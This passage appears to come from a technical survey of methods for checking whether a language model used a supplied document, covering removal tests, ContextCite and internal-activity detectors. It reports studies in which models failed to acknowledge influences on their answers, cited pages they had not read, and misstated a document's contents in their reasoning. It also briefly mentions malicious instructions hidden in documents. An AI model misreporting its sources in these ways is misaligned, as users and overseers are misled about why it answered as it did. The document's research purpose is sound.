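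Evidence from inside one model suggests why planted words work. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B either a relevant or an irrelevant document and swapped parts of its internal activity between the two runs. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the document and the question named the same thing, such as Uganda. The model's internal state at the answer was not among the strongest influences. The model may therefore choose its citation in parallel with producing its answer, but van Dort and Heuss didn't trace how it produced the answer, and they ran this analysis with only one document at a time.

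### Whether models report their sources truthfully

A citation is one kind of self-report. Models also describe what they consulted in their visible reasoning, or when someone asks them afterwards.

For agents that search the web, logs provide a way to check citations that doesn't depend on the model's own account. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) compared the links that agents cited with the pages they had opened, and found that five systems cited mostly from search results without opening the page. Such citations can still be faithful, since a search result can contain the fact that the agent needed, but a reader who sees a link to a long report will probably assume that the agent read more than an excerpt. Even when an agent opens a page, it may not see the full text. The agent QUEST visited many of the pages it cited but received only extracts filtered for what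 it was looking for.

Visible reasoning can be wrong about what a document contains. In an example from *Beyond Correctness* (2025), Search-R1 retrieved a text describing a man as the son of Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman. Its reasoning then included the false claim that there was no information about Louisa Goldman's husband. The claim may still be an accurate sign that the model had overlooked the sentence, as in case B.

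A model's report of what influenced its answer is harder to check, because someone has to establish what changed the answer. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, asked eleven leading models questions along with a user's suggested answer, and told them to end by naming any information their answer depended on. The researchers then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when it was included, but at most once in the four repeats without it.

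Nine of the eleven models acknowledged the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had influenced their answer. The rate was 10% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 17% for GPT-6.1-sol. GPT-5 mini acknowledged the suggestion in 71% of these cases, but also in 65% of the cases where the suggestion had made no difference, so its acknowledgements were weak evidence of influence.

These were suggestions from a user, and models may treat documents differently. The study tested passages only on smaller open models, which tended to make the opposite error. Before any extra training, Qwen3-8B often credited a passage that hadn't affected its answer. When the passages came from a search tool, it credited 94% of those that had changed its answer and 49% of those that hadn't. In a self-report, case D would look like a model crediting a source that made no difference.

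A model's reasoning may disclose more about what influenced its answer than the answer itself does. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that models from several families acknowledged hints more often in their reasoning than in their final answers. Zhou and colleagues trained a model to admit in its reasoning when a suggestion was shaping its answer. After training, its reasoning missed 20% of the suggestions that had influenced the answer and wrongly credited 32% of those that hadn't, while its final answers did no better than chance. A user who sees only the final answer would miss what the reasoning disclosed.

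Asking the model afterwards also gives mixed results. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Llama-3.1-70B identified the most influential document on only 26% of questions. It had about nine documents to choose from on average, so guessing would have been right about 11% of the time. Its reports therefore contained some information, but not much.

Afendulev and colleagues examined where such reports come from. They had four open models answer simple factual questions with a short document in the context, then asked whether the answer came from the document or from the model's own knowledge. Removing or replacing the document after the model had answered never changed the report. But when the researchers copied in the keys and values the model had stored for the same question and answer in a run with a different document, the report always matched that other run. The models were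 evidently drawing on a trace of the earlier processing rather than rechecking the document.

That gives self-reports some connection to how the answer arose, but the trace may record only that a relevant document was present. A model that reads "The capital of France is Paris" and answers "Paris" reports the document as its source, although it would have given the same answer without the document. In case D, the model could name the contract as its source because it had detected a notice clause, even if the 30 days came from its training.

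## Changing the documents and watching the answer

One way to tell whether a model used a document is to change the document and ask the question again. Under this test, a clause in the document counts as used only if the model's answer would have been different without it. The test doesn't rely on the wording of the answer or on the model's own account of what it used.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) argue in *ContextCite* that if part of the context led the model to a statement, removing that part should substantially affect the response. This approach is especially useful when the answer is wrong. If the model answers 60 days because it took the figure from the payment clause, a search for supporting text finds nothing, but a removal test identifies that clause, so the company learns what the model misread.

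The planting tests in the previous section also edited documents, but they tracked the citation. The tests in this section track the answer.

### Deleting, altering and replacing

Deletion removes one passage and leaves the rest. If the answer changes, the passage made a difference, given everything else in the context. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the passage, or it may have used the passage the first time and then drawn the same information from another passage or from its training.

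Alteration keeps the passage but changes the fact, for example from 45 days to 60. If the answer becomes 60, the figure almost certainly came from the clause. If the answer doesn't change, the number in the clause had no effect on it. An answer that changes to match an alteration is stronger evidence than one that changes after a deletion, because a deletion can disturb an answer in many ways, whereas a model has little reason to say 60 unless it took the number from the clause.

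Replacement means swapping the whole document for another of the same kind, such as a different supplier's contract. If the answer stays the same even though the new contract has different terms, nothing particular to the first contract influenced it. If the answer changes, something in the contract mattered, but the test doesn't show which clause. Replacement is a better comparison than removing the contract, because a model without a contract may output a request for the file, which shows only that the missing file affected the output.

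Any edit can change the answer simply because it alters the input, even if the model didn't rely on the edited content. A careful tester therefore makes a similar edit to an unrelated clause and checks that the answer stays the same.

### What alteration reveals in case D

In case D, the contract sets 30 days, and the model gives its default answer, which is also 30. The table compares this model with one that takes its answer from the clause.

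| Contract the model receives | Model that reads the clause | Model that answers from habit |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with 30 days | 30 | 30 |
| Notice clause deleted | 30, or "not stated" | 30 |
| 30 altered to 45 | 45 | 30 |
| Another contract, with 60 days | 60 | 30 |

The two models give the same answer when they are given the original contract, so that answer can't distinguish them. Deleting the clause may not distinguish them either, because a model that reads the clause when it is there may fall back on the customary period when it isn't. Changing the 30 in the clause to 45 does distinguish them, but it requires asking one more question.

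The result can depend on how the documents are edited. In tests by Abbas and colleagues, one model followed the altered passages for most of the facts it could already state without the documents. Deleting those passages would have suggested that they had no influence, because the model could still have given the same answers.

Altering the document also exposes the failures in cases A, B and C, but it doesn't distinguish between them, because changing 45 to 60 leaves the answer at 30 in all three. If the company gives the model page 34 by itself, the model will probably answer 45 in cases A and B, since the page fits and has little text around it, but will probably still answer 30 in case C. To separate case A from case B, the company has to check what text reached the model.

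### How ContextCite searches a whole context

Editing one clause works if someone already suspects which clause matters. ContextCite searches for the influential parts of a context without requiring such a suspicion. It takes the model's response *R* to a question *Q* about a context *C* and proceeds as follows.

1. Split the context into *d* sources, usually sentences.
2. Choose a random subset to keep, giving each sentence a one-in-two chance. A list *v* records the choice, with 1 for each sentence kept and 0 for each one removed.
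3. Give the model the shortened context and compute the probability that it would write its original response. The model doesn't write a new one.
4. Repeat this with other random subsets, typically 32 in all.
5. Fit a simple model that predicts the probability from the list of sentences kept.

In symbols, the measured quantity is

*f*(*v*) = *p*(*R* | the part of *C* that *v* keeps, *Q*)

and the method converts it to a logit:

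*g*(*v*) = log[*f*(*v*) / (1 − *f*(*v*))]

The conversion helps because a straight line fitted to probabilities could predict values below 0 or above 1, while a logit can take any value. ContextCite then approximates *g* by a sum with one weight per sentence:

*g*(*v*) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*_d*v*_d

It chooses the weights with LASSO, a form of regression that minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty, λ(|*w*₁| + … + |*w*_d|). The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero. Each remaining weight is its sentence's attribution score, an estimate of how much keeping the sentence raises the logit of the response.

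Thirty-two runs are usually enough, even for a long document, because most statements depend on only a few sentences. If *k* sentences matter out of *d*, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to *k* log *d*, so going from 100 sentences to 1,000 raises it by only half. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. Two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer, and the effect of removing both was about equal to the sum of their separate effects.

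ContextCite can also score one statement from a longer answer by computing the probability of that statement given the words before it. The same 32 runs work for every statement, so a company can use them to check both the notice period and the late-payment penalty.

### How well the weights predict removals

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two measures to check the scores. The top-*k* log-probability drop removes the *k* highest-scoring sources and records the fall in the log-probability of the response:

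log *p*(*R* | *C*, *Q*) − log *p*(*R* | *C* without the top *k* sources, *Q*)

If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.10, the log probability drops by log 9, or about 2.2. A method that produces larger drops has found sources that matter more.

The other measure, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), tests all the weights together. It takes new random subsets of the context and adds up the weights of the sentences in each one. It then compares the ranking of the subsets by these sums with their ranking by the actual probability of the response. A score of 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

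The team tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of two question-answering datasets and one news-summary dataset. With 32 runs, it matched or beat scores based on attention weights, gradients, similarity of wording, and leave-one-out, which removes each sentence in turn. Attention weights came close for Llama but did badly for Phi, so a method that works on one model may fail on another. ContextCite also ranked malicious instructions hidden in a document as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

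Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, repeated the evaluation on Llama-3-8B and two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. ContextCite's LDS ranged from 0.77 to 0.97. They point out that this measure favours ContextCite, since both use random removals. The high scores show that the weights predict what happens when text is removed, but this may not show what the model used, especially when the documents repeat information.

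### When two clauses say the same thing

Contracts often repeat their main terms. Suppose the termination clause sets a notice period of 45 days and a schedule of key terms states it again. The model answers 45, with these invented probabilities:

| Context | Probability of answering 45 days |
|---|---|
| Both clauses present | 0.90 |
| Termination clause removed | 0.88 |
| Schedule entry removed | 0.87 |
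| Both removed | 0.10 |

Removing both clauses lowers the probability by 0.80, but removing only one lowers it by 0.02 or 0.03, depending on the clause. The model depended on the contract for its figure, but either clause was enough, so removing them one at a time wrongly suggests that neither mattered. Philosophers call this overdetermination. It makes the simplest version of the counterfactual view too strict, because a clause can influence an answer that would have been the same without it.

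*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the extreme case, where three contributors supply the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Removing any one of them leaves the score at 14, so leave-one-out gives each contributor zero credit.

ContextCite handles the two clauses better because a quarter of its random subsets lack both. A straight line fitted to the four logits, without the penalty, gives each clause a weight of about 2.2, so the method finds both. But the line also predicts that removing one clause would cut the probability from 0.96 to about 0.73, when it hardly changes. The method works less well with more copies. If the contract states the period five times, only about one run in 32 removes all five statements. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the linear model may fail when many sources contain the same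 information, and suggest holding back a few runs to check its predictions.

A more direct solution is to measure the effects of combinations as well as single sources. In the example, either clause alone raises the logit by a little over 4, and the extra term for having both is −3.9. The term is negative because the clauses are redundant, so once the model has one, the other adds almost nothing. Measuring every combination is difficult because there are so many; 100 sentences already make 4,950 pairs. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) assumes that only a few combinations matter and designs the removals to find them. The method handles about 1,000 inputs and reproduced models' outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that score each input separately.

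SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for 100 inputs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cut this roughly tenfold. When a large combination matters, smaller combinations within it usually matter too, and the method uses this pattern to narrow the search. It was about 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO, the type of regression that ContextCite uses. LASSO's accuracy levelled off with more runs, which suggests that it was limited by the missing combinations rather than by a shortage of data.

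Another solution is to divide the credit using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what a source adds over every order in which the sources could be added. It gives the two clauses 0.395 and 0.405, which add up to the full 0.80. However, the exact calculation needs a result for every subset of the documents, and 20 documents have more than a million subsets. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that it is feasible only for small numbers of documents. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) proposes an approximation based on clusters of documents. *MaxShapley* (2025) is fast, but it relies on another model's ratings of how well each source supports the answer, so it doesn't measure whether the answering model used those sources.

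Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, take the opposite approach and credit a source only for information that the rest of the context lacks. In their example, someone asks the way to a café, one passer-by gives directions and another repeats them. The first should get most of the credit. But their formula gives exact duplicates a score of zero each. Such a score could help someone trim repeated text from a prompt, but the company would conclude from it that neither clause mattered.

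Redundancy also occurs outside invented examples. Trinh and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity with six passages each, and measured how much the passages improved accuracy. For Qwen3-32B, the three passages that TracLLM, another removal method, ranked highest produced the whole improvement on their own. Removing those three lost only 44% of it, so the other three could evidently produce much of the same improvement.

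A good test therefore asks two things: what happens without the passage, and what happens with nothing else. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, put both into formulas. For a statement *r* and a set of cited sentences *E*,

drop = log *p*(*r* | *C*) − log *p*(*r* | *C* without *E*)

hold = log *p*(*r* | *E* only) − log *p*(*r* | *C*)

A large drop means the sentences were necessary, and a hold near zero or above means they were sufficient. The termination clause has a drop of only 0.02, but the model could probably answer 45 from that clause alone, whereas it couldn't from the list of addresses. In an alteration test, the tester should change the period everywhere it appears, or the contract will contradict itself.

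### When memory fills the gap

Removing a passage may not change the answer if the model learned the same fact in training. Cohen-Wang and colleagues warn that ContextCite can therefore give a low score to a source that supports the answer.

Trinh and colleagues tested how attribution scores change when a model has already learned the content. They trained three open models on a collection of cybersecurity texts and compared the scores before and after. Half of each question's six passages came from that collection and half from texts the models had not trained on. The training changed which passages four attribution methods ranked highest. Agreement between the rankings before and after was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Scores shifted down for ContextCite and two other methods that rely on the probability of the response. The team also adapted each method to label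 passages as learned or new. The best was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

They conclude that the methods give unfaithful results when the model already knows the material, which goes further than the evidence. If a model has learned a fact, the passage makes less difference to its answer, so a score that measures this difference should be lower. The problem is that a low score can mean either that the passage was irrelevant or that the model could answer without it. The labelling test also doesn't show how well these methods would detect case D, because the labels record whether a passage was in the training collection, and a model can still take its answer from a passage it has seen before.

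Changing a value in the document avoids much of this trouble, because a model can't have memorised a value the tester just invented. Asking the question once with no document also helps, because it shows what the model would say unaided.

### Edits that change too much

An altered contract has to remain believable. If someone changes a 30-day notice period to 4,000 days, a model may read the clause, reasonably take the number for a typing error and answer 30. The tester would then wrongly conclude that the model ignored the clause. Changing the period to 45 or 60 days makes this less likely. The tester also has to update anything that depends on the figure, such as a worked example that calculates the agreement's final day.

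Deleting text can change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "he" refers to John instead of Charlie. Some researchers leave the text in place and block the model's attention to it, as *Tokengeist* (2026) does when it applies ContextCite to conversations between users and AI agents. Blocking keeps every other word in its original position, but it doesn't prevent the change in who "he" refers to.

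A model's earlier sentences can also hide the influence of a document. Suppose it writes, "Either party must give 45 days' notice. Notice given on 1 March therefore takes effect on 15 April." To score the second sentence, ContextCite holds the first one fixed. The answer already contains the 45 days, so removing the notice clause from the document has little effect on the second sentence, even though the date depends on that clause. Scoring the two sentences together solves the problem here. For longer chains, *Tokengeist* recursively traces each statement to the earlier step it came from.

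### Noise and cost

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. If a model answers 45 in nine runs out of ten, a single different answer after an edit could be due to chance. The tester has to repeat the question several times with each version of the contract and compare how often each answer appears.

ContextCite avoids this noise by computing the probability of the original response instead of generating new ones. But that probability depends on the wording as well as the content. Removing a clause might make "45 calendar days" less likely than "45 days" without affecting the number. Scoring only the number reduces the problem. Trinh and colleagues instead measure whether the model still gets the answer right.

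The number of runs depends on how much the tester wants to know. Altering one fact takes one extra run, or a few dozen with repeats. ContextCite with 32 runs takes about 32 times as much computation as producing the answer, though the runs can be done in parallel. Each run drops about half the text, so the 40-page contract would require roughly one to two million tokens of input, based on Anthropic's estimate of its length. Leave-one-out needs a run for every sentence plus one for the full text. The Wikipedia articles in one of ContextCite's test sets average 166 sentences, so leave-one-out would need an average of 167 runs per answer.

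Extra runs improve ContextCite's results. When Chuang and colleagues used its top sources as citations, the citations' combined score for precision and recall averaged 64.3 with 32 runs and 68.9 with 256. GPT-4o judged the citations by whether they supported the statements, so the gain is only indirect evidence that the method got better at detecting which sources the model used.

### Faster methods, and which ones work through an API

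*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several shortcuts to make leave-one-out more than 300 times faster on models of about 70 billion parameters. It reuses the keys and values already stored for the text before each deleted sentence, which halves the computation. It can remove whole paragraphs first, then test individual sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered. It can also use a smaller model from the same family to estimate the effects. On one dataset, the half of the sources that the small model ranked highest included 90% of those that mattered to the large model's answer.

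*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) presents AT2, a method that does most of its computation in advance. A model's attention heads each calculate their own set of attention weights, and AT2 learns which heads' weights predict the effect of removing text. This training uses 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, or about 64,000 runs. AT2 can then score a new answer in less than half the time of a single run, about as accurately as methods that perform many removals for every answer.

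In the most recent advance, *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) estimate every leave-one-out effect with a number of runs that doesn't depend on the length of the context. Their method can block each passage partially, anywhere from not at all to fully. They measure how the response's probability starts to change as they begin to block passages, and use this to estimate the effect of blocking each one fully. For an error of size ε, the method needs a number of runs proportional to √log(1/ε)/ε, so halving the error slightly more than doubles the number of runs. They also proved that no method with access to the same information can do better by more than a constant factor.

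The guarantee holds only if effects that depend on several small changes at once shrink quickly enough. The team found signs of this in a test with a one-billion-parameter model and 12 short passages. The test was so small that, the team says, removing each passage directly might have been faster. The method estimates leave-one-out effects, so even a perfect estimate would miss the two clauses that both state 45 days.

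Most of these methods need more access than a company has to a commercial model. Software sends text to a model and receives its answer through an interface called an API. An ordinary API may return only the answer, or may add probabilities only for the words the model generated, but ContextCite needs the probability of a response chosen beforehand.

| Method | What it needs | Usable through an ordinary API? |
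|---|---|---|
| Deletion, alteration or replacement | The model's answers | Yes |
| ContextCite | The probability of a fixed response | Only if the API can score supplied text |
| SPEX and ProxySPEX | A numerical score for each edited input | Yes, if the output can provide one, but with thousands of runs |
| AttriBoT | Stored keys and values, or a smaller related model | Only in part |
| AT2 | Attention weights | No |
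| Liaw and colleagues' method | Gradients and control over attention | No |

Kang and colleagues applied SPEX to GPT-4o mini, a closed model, so some of the more elaborate tests can work on closed models. AttriBoT's smaller model could also score an answer written by a closed model, since it needs only the text. But Liu and colleagues tested substitutes from the same family as the original model, and an unrelated model might depend on different clauses.

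A company with only API access can count answers instead of measuring probabilities. It could ask about the notice period 20 times with the clause set to 30 days and 20 times with it changed to 45. If the model answers 30 in 19 of the first 20 runs and 45 in 18 of the second 20, it is using the clause. If it answers 30 every time, the change has no detectable effect on the answer. The company can repeat the test on a handful of contracts before relying on the tool for hundreds.

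## Reading the model's internal activity

Altering the clause in case D shows whether the model used it or gave its usual answer of 30 days. But the altered contract contradicts that answer, and a model may process a document that contradicts its usual answer differently from one that matches it. Some researchers therefore examine the calculations inside the model that produced the original answer.

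Yu and colleagues argue that if the model's memory and the document lead to the same words, any evidence of which one mattered must lie in the model's internal calculations. This is a good reason to examine them, but researchers may not be able to interpret what they find. The approach can also be practical, because some detectors can score an answer while the model is writing it, without altered documents or extra runs.

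### Layers, heads and hidden states

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Llama-2-7B, an open model that several of these studies use, has 32. For every token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called a hidden state, and each layer adds to it:

*x*(after the layer) = *x*(before the layer) + *a* + *m*

The term *a* comes from the layer's attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. Llama-2-7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in all. The term *m* comes from the feed-forward block, which works on each token separately and holds much of the model's parametric knowledge. So attention mostly brings in information from the document and feed-forward blocks mostly add parametric knowledge, though the division is far from strict.

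Researchers can also convert the hidden state at an intermediate layer directly into word probabilities, skipping the remaining layers. This technique, the logit lens, shows which answer the model favours at that point. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) applied it to 31 models given a false statement about a country's capital. In every model family, the document's answer and the remembered one separated clearly only in the second half of the layers.

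### Lookback Lens: where the model attends

A model that invents a detail may be attending less to the document and more to the words it has just written. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, built a detector on this idea. For each head, they calculate the average attention weight on the tokens of the context, *A*(context), and on the tokens of the answer so far, *A*(new). The lookback ratio is

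*A*(context) / (*A*(context) + *A*(new))

Suppose the context has 1,000 tokens and the model has written 20. A head that puts 90% of its attention on the context gives each context token 0.0009 on average and each answer token 0.005, so its ratio is about 0.15. A head that puts 99% on the context has a ratio of about 0.66.

Because the formula uses averages, the ratio also depends on the document's length. With a 60,000-token contract, the head that puts 90% of its attention on the context would have a ratio of about 0.003. A detector trained on short articles might therefore give wrong results on a long contract.

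The detector averages each head's ratio over a stretch of the answer and passes the 1,024 averages to a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each head and estimates the probability that the stretch is accurate. To train it, the team had Llama-2-7B-Chat write 1,000 news summaries and answer 2,655 questions from supplied passages. GPT-4o then marked the phrases that the source didn't support.

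The table compares the detector with a classifier that reads the hidden states at layer 28, on a task the detector hadn't trained on. The measure is AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random good example above a random bad one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Test | Lookback Lens | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Marked phrases, trained on questions, tested on summaries | 0.85 | 0.84 |
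| Marked phrases, trained on summaries, tested on questions | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| 8-token chunks, trained on questions, tested on summaries | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 8-token chunks, trained on summaries, tested on questions | 0.66 | 0.59 |

The lower two rows are closer to real use, where nobody has marked the suspect phrases in advance. An AUC of 0.66 is better than guessing, but too low to rely on when checking a single notice period.

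The learned weights also show that, for some heads, a higher lookback ratio went with more invented content, so more attention to the document isn't always a good sign. Chuang and colleagues suggest that these heads keep the answer consistent with itself, which requires attending to what the model has already written. A detector that used only the heads with positive weights did worse than one that also used the heads with negative weights.

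A larger problem for case D is that GPT-4o labeled whether the documents supported the answer, not whether the model used them. The detector learned to reproduce those labels, so it predicts the same thing as a check of the text, even though it reads the model's internal activity.

### ReDeEP: what the model carries forward and what it adds

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) measures the contributions of the document and the model's memory separately. It focuses on "copying heads", which carry information from one token to another, and on feed-forward blocks in the later layers.

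The External Context Score measures, for each attention head, how closely the model's current state resembles the text the head attends to. It is the similarity between the hidden state of the token the model is processing and the average final-layer hidden state of the 10% of context tokens that the head attends to most.

The Parametric Knowledge Score uses the logit lens just before and just after a feed-forward block, and measures how far the block changed the word probabilities:

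score = JSD(probabilities before, probabilities after)

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the model gives "45" a probability of 70% and "30" a probability of 30% before the block, and the reverse after it, the score is about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 0.69.

ReDeEP then combines the two scores:

risk = α × (sum of the feed-forward scores) − β × (sum of the copying-head scores)

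The weights α and β come from a regression on labelled answers. The risk is high when the feed-forward blocks change the prediction a lot and the copying heads carry little of the document forward.

In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had higher context scores in supported answers than in unsupported ones, and the later feed-forward blocks had higher knowledge scores in unsupported answers. The team then added noise to the copying heads' attention and amplified the later feed-forward blocks. Both changes disrupted supported answers more than the same changes did elsewhere in the model, which suggests that these parts affect whether an answer is supported.

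Sun and colleagues also found that copying heads sometimes miss the relevant text, but more often the model loses the information after these heads attend to it. In the contract example, a head could put most of its weight on the 45-day clause, and the figure could still be missing from the answer. Judging by attention weights alone, the model would then appear to have used the clause.

The table compares the AUC of the better of ReDeEP's two versions with that of the best competing method in each test. RAGTruth is a collection of hand-labelled answers, and Dolly is a set of tasks with accurate source text.

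| Model | RAGTruth: ReDeEP | RAGTruth: best competitor | Dolly: ReDeEP | Dolly: best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

ReDeEP's improvement on RAGTruth is small. For Llama-2-7B, its closest competitor was RAGAS, which compares the answer with the documents without looking inside the model. The two are comparable because ReDeEP's labels also record whether the documents support the answer.

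The team acknowledges that the two scores are also indirect measures. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric, so a block that moved the model's prediction from 30 to 45 would get the same score as one that moved it from 45 to 30. A high score shows that the block changed the prediction, but the change could come from processing the document or from memory.

ReDeEP would probably pass case D. When the model already knew the correct answer, its copying heads had higher context scores and its feed-forward blocks had lower knowledge scores than when it invented one. Models may read familiar material more accurately, or the scores may not separate reading from recall when both give the same answer. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

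### Computational Reality Monitoring: familiar and unfamiliar documents

Yu and colleagues designed their method, Computational Reality Monitoring (CRM), for cases where the document and memory agree. Its labels record whether a document was in the model's training data. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model once with the document in its context and once without it.
2. At each of 10 to 23 selected layers, subtract the last token's hidden state in the run without the document from its hidden state in the run with it.
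3. Project each difference onto a fixed direction, which reduces it to a single number.
4. Give these numbers to a classifier that predicts whether the document was in the training data.

The projection for layer ℓ is

LTS_ℓ = ⟨*h*_ℓ^c − *h*_ℓ^0, *v*_ℓ⟩

LTS stands for latent trajectory shift. *h*_ℓ^c is the hidden state with the document, and *h*_ℓ^0 is the hidden state without it. *v*_ℓ is the direction in which the differences between the two varied most across 100 calibration examples. The brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For example, if the difference were (2, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), the projection would be 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.

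The team tested nine versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using 250 Wikipedia passages for each. CRM's AUC ranged from 0.71 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 0.95 for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. For each model, the best of three baselines that used the probability the model assigned to the passage scored 0.55 to 0.60. The full method also includes a few measures of the output, but removing them changed the AUC by less than 0.01 on average, so nearly all the information came from the hidden states.

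CRM estimates whether a document was in the training data, in which case the model could answer from memory. The team says that it doesn't establish the source of any particular answer. A model can still read the supplied copy of a document it saw in training, and it can answer from memory when a new document resembles its training data. For example, CRM would correctly classify a private supplier contract as unfamiliar, but the model could still answer "30 days" without using the contract, because that period is customary.

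CRM's classifier may have learned partly to tell older text from newer text, rather than familiar text from unfamiliar text. The passages labelled as training data came from Wikipedia before March 2017, and the others came from after February 2018. All nine models date from 2024, so they had probably trained on many of the later passages too. The team repeated the test on three models with passages matched by topic, and the AUC changed by less than 0.06, but the matching didn't remove the difference in dates.

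On another benchmark, MIMIR, CRM did no better than chance, with AUCs of 0.485 to 0.552 on three models. Yu and colleagues attribute this to MIMIR's two groups coming from different collections of text, so that whether the model has seen a document is confounded with the kind of document it is. But a difference in kind should make the groups easier to separate. The low scores are at least as consistent with a weak familiarity signal that was boosted in the earlier tests by other differences between the groups in those tests.

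A classifier can detect some of the signal without comparing the two runs. One that read only the model's final hidden state for the document had an average AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for CRM, though it beat CRM on both Llama models. Recognising a document evidently changes the model's hidden state whether or not it affects the answer.

### Separate heads or shared ones

Building a more reliable detector would require knowing which parts of a model determine whether it answers from the document or from memory. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, proposed that separate attention heads draw on each source. They gave models prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" and disabled different parts to see what changed. The later layers contained "memory heads", which helped produce "Paris", and "context heads", which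 helped produce "Rome".

Disabling selected attention heads gave considerable control over whether a model answered from memory or from the context. Across eight models, disabling one set of heads raised the average share of answers from memory from 49.7% to 93.7%. Disabling another set raised the share from the context from 50.3% to 88.8%. Heads identified using questions about capitals also worked for questions about official languages and for longer documents.

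In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (ICML 2025), Li, Chen and Tong found that an attention head's role can depend on the document. They tested Gemma-2b with a one-sentence false claim and with a full paragraph supporting such a claim. The table shows how removing each of four influential heads changed the probability of the document's answer.

| Head removed | One-sentence claim | Supporting paragraph |
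|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

All four heads suppressed the context's answer with the one-sentence claim, but two of them promoted it with the paragraph. Li and colleagues conclude that influential heads can carry both memory and context, and that their effect depends on what earlier layers pass to them.

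Combining edits also gave uneven results. When the team tried to restore the remembered answer against a supporting paragraph, editing the best component raised the answer's probability from 0.03 to 0.12, and editing the best three raised it to 0.24, but editing the best ten raised it only to 0.14. If each head had a fixed and separate function, adding more useful edits should not have lowered the probability.

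The two accounts disagree less than they seem to. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their heads may have other functions, and Li and colleagues found some heads with consistent effects across different kinds of conflict, which they used to steer models in either direction. Some heads therefore do seem to specialise, but a detector that assigns each head a permanent role could give wrong results on an unfamiliar kind of document. This risk applies to ReDeEP, which uses a fixed set of copying heads.

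One of Jin's experiments also suggests that an answer can depend on both memory and context. The researchers gave GPT-2 XL two statements about a country's capital, one true and one false. Its answer matched its memory 97.6% of the time, but it copied the name from the matching statement instead of retrieving it from memory. Memory apparently determined only which statement it copied from. In case D, the model might similarly copy "30" from the clause because 30 matches its memory. If it still answered 30 when the clause said 45, it would fail the alteration test, even though it had copied its original answer from the page.

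### Whether the model uses the directions that can steer it

Other researchers look for a direction in the hidden states that controls whether the model relies on the document or its memory. If adding this direction, which is a list of numbers, to the hidden states makes the model follow the document more often, then the direction can steer the choice. But the model may not use that direction when nobody intervenes.

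In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) gave small open models the same false claim worded with high authority ("The grass is definitely purple") or low authority ("There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple"). They computed an authority direction from prompts with true claims by subtracting the average hidden state for low-authority wording from the average for high-authority wording.

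Steering Qwen2.5-7B by adding a multiple of this direction on low-authority prompts raised the share of answers that followed the context from 14% to 76%. Subtracting it on high-authority prompts lowered the share from 90% to 6%.

To test whether the unedited model relies on the direction, the researchers swapped values that occur naturally. For a low-authority prompt, they replaced the hidden state's component along the direction with the one from the matching high-authority prompt:

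*h*′ = *h*_low + (*z*_high − *z*_low)*s*

Here *s* is the direction and *z* is each prompt's position along it. They made this replacement at eight layers and also did the reverse, giving high-authority prompts the low-authority values. If the model uses the direction, the swaps should reproduce some of the wording's effect.

They report that the swaps reproduced 68% of the effect in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo, while random directions reproduced almost none. The measure adds the results of the two swaps, so a perfect result would be 200%, and each swap reproduced on average about 34%, 28% and 15% of the effect. The direction therefore influences the choice in the unedited models, but much of the effect must depend on other internal activity.

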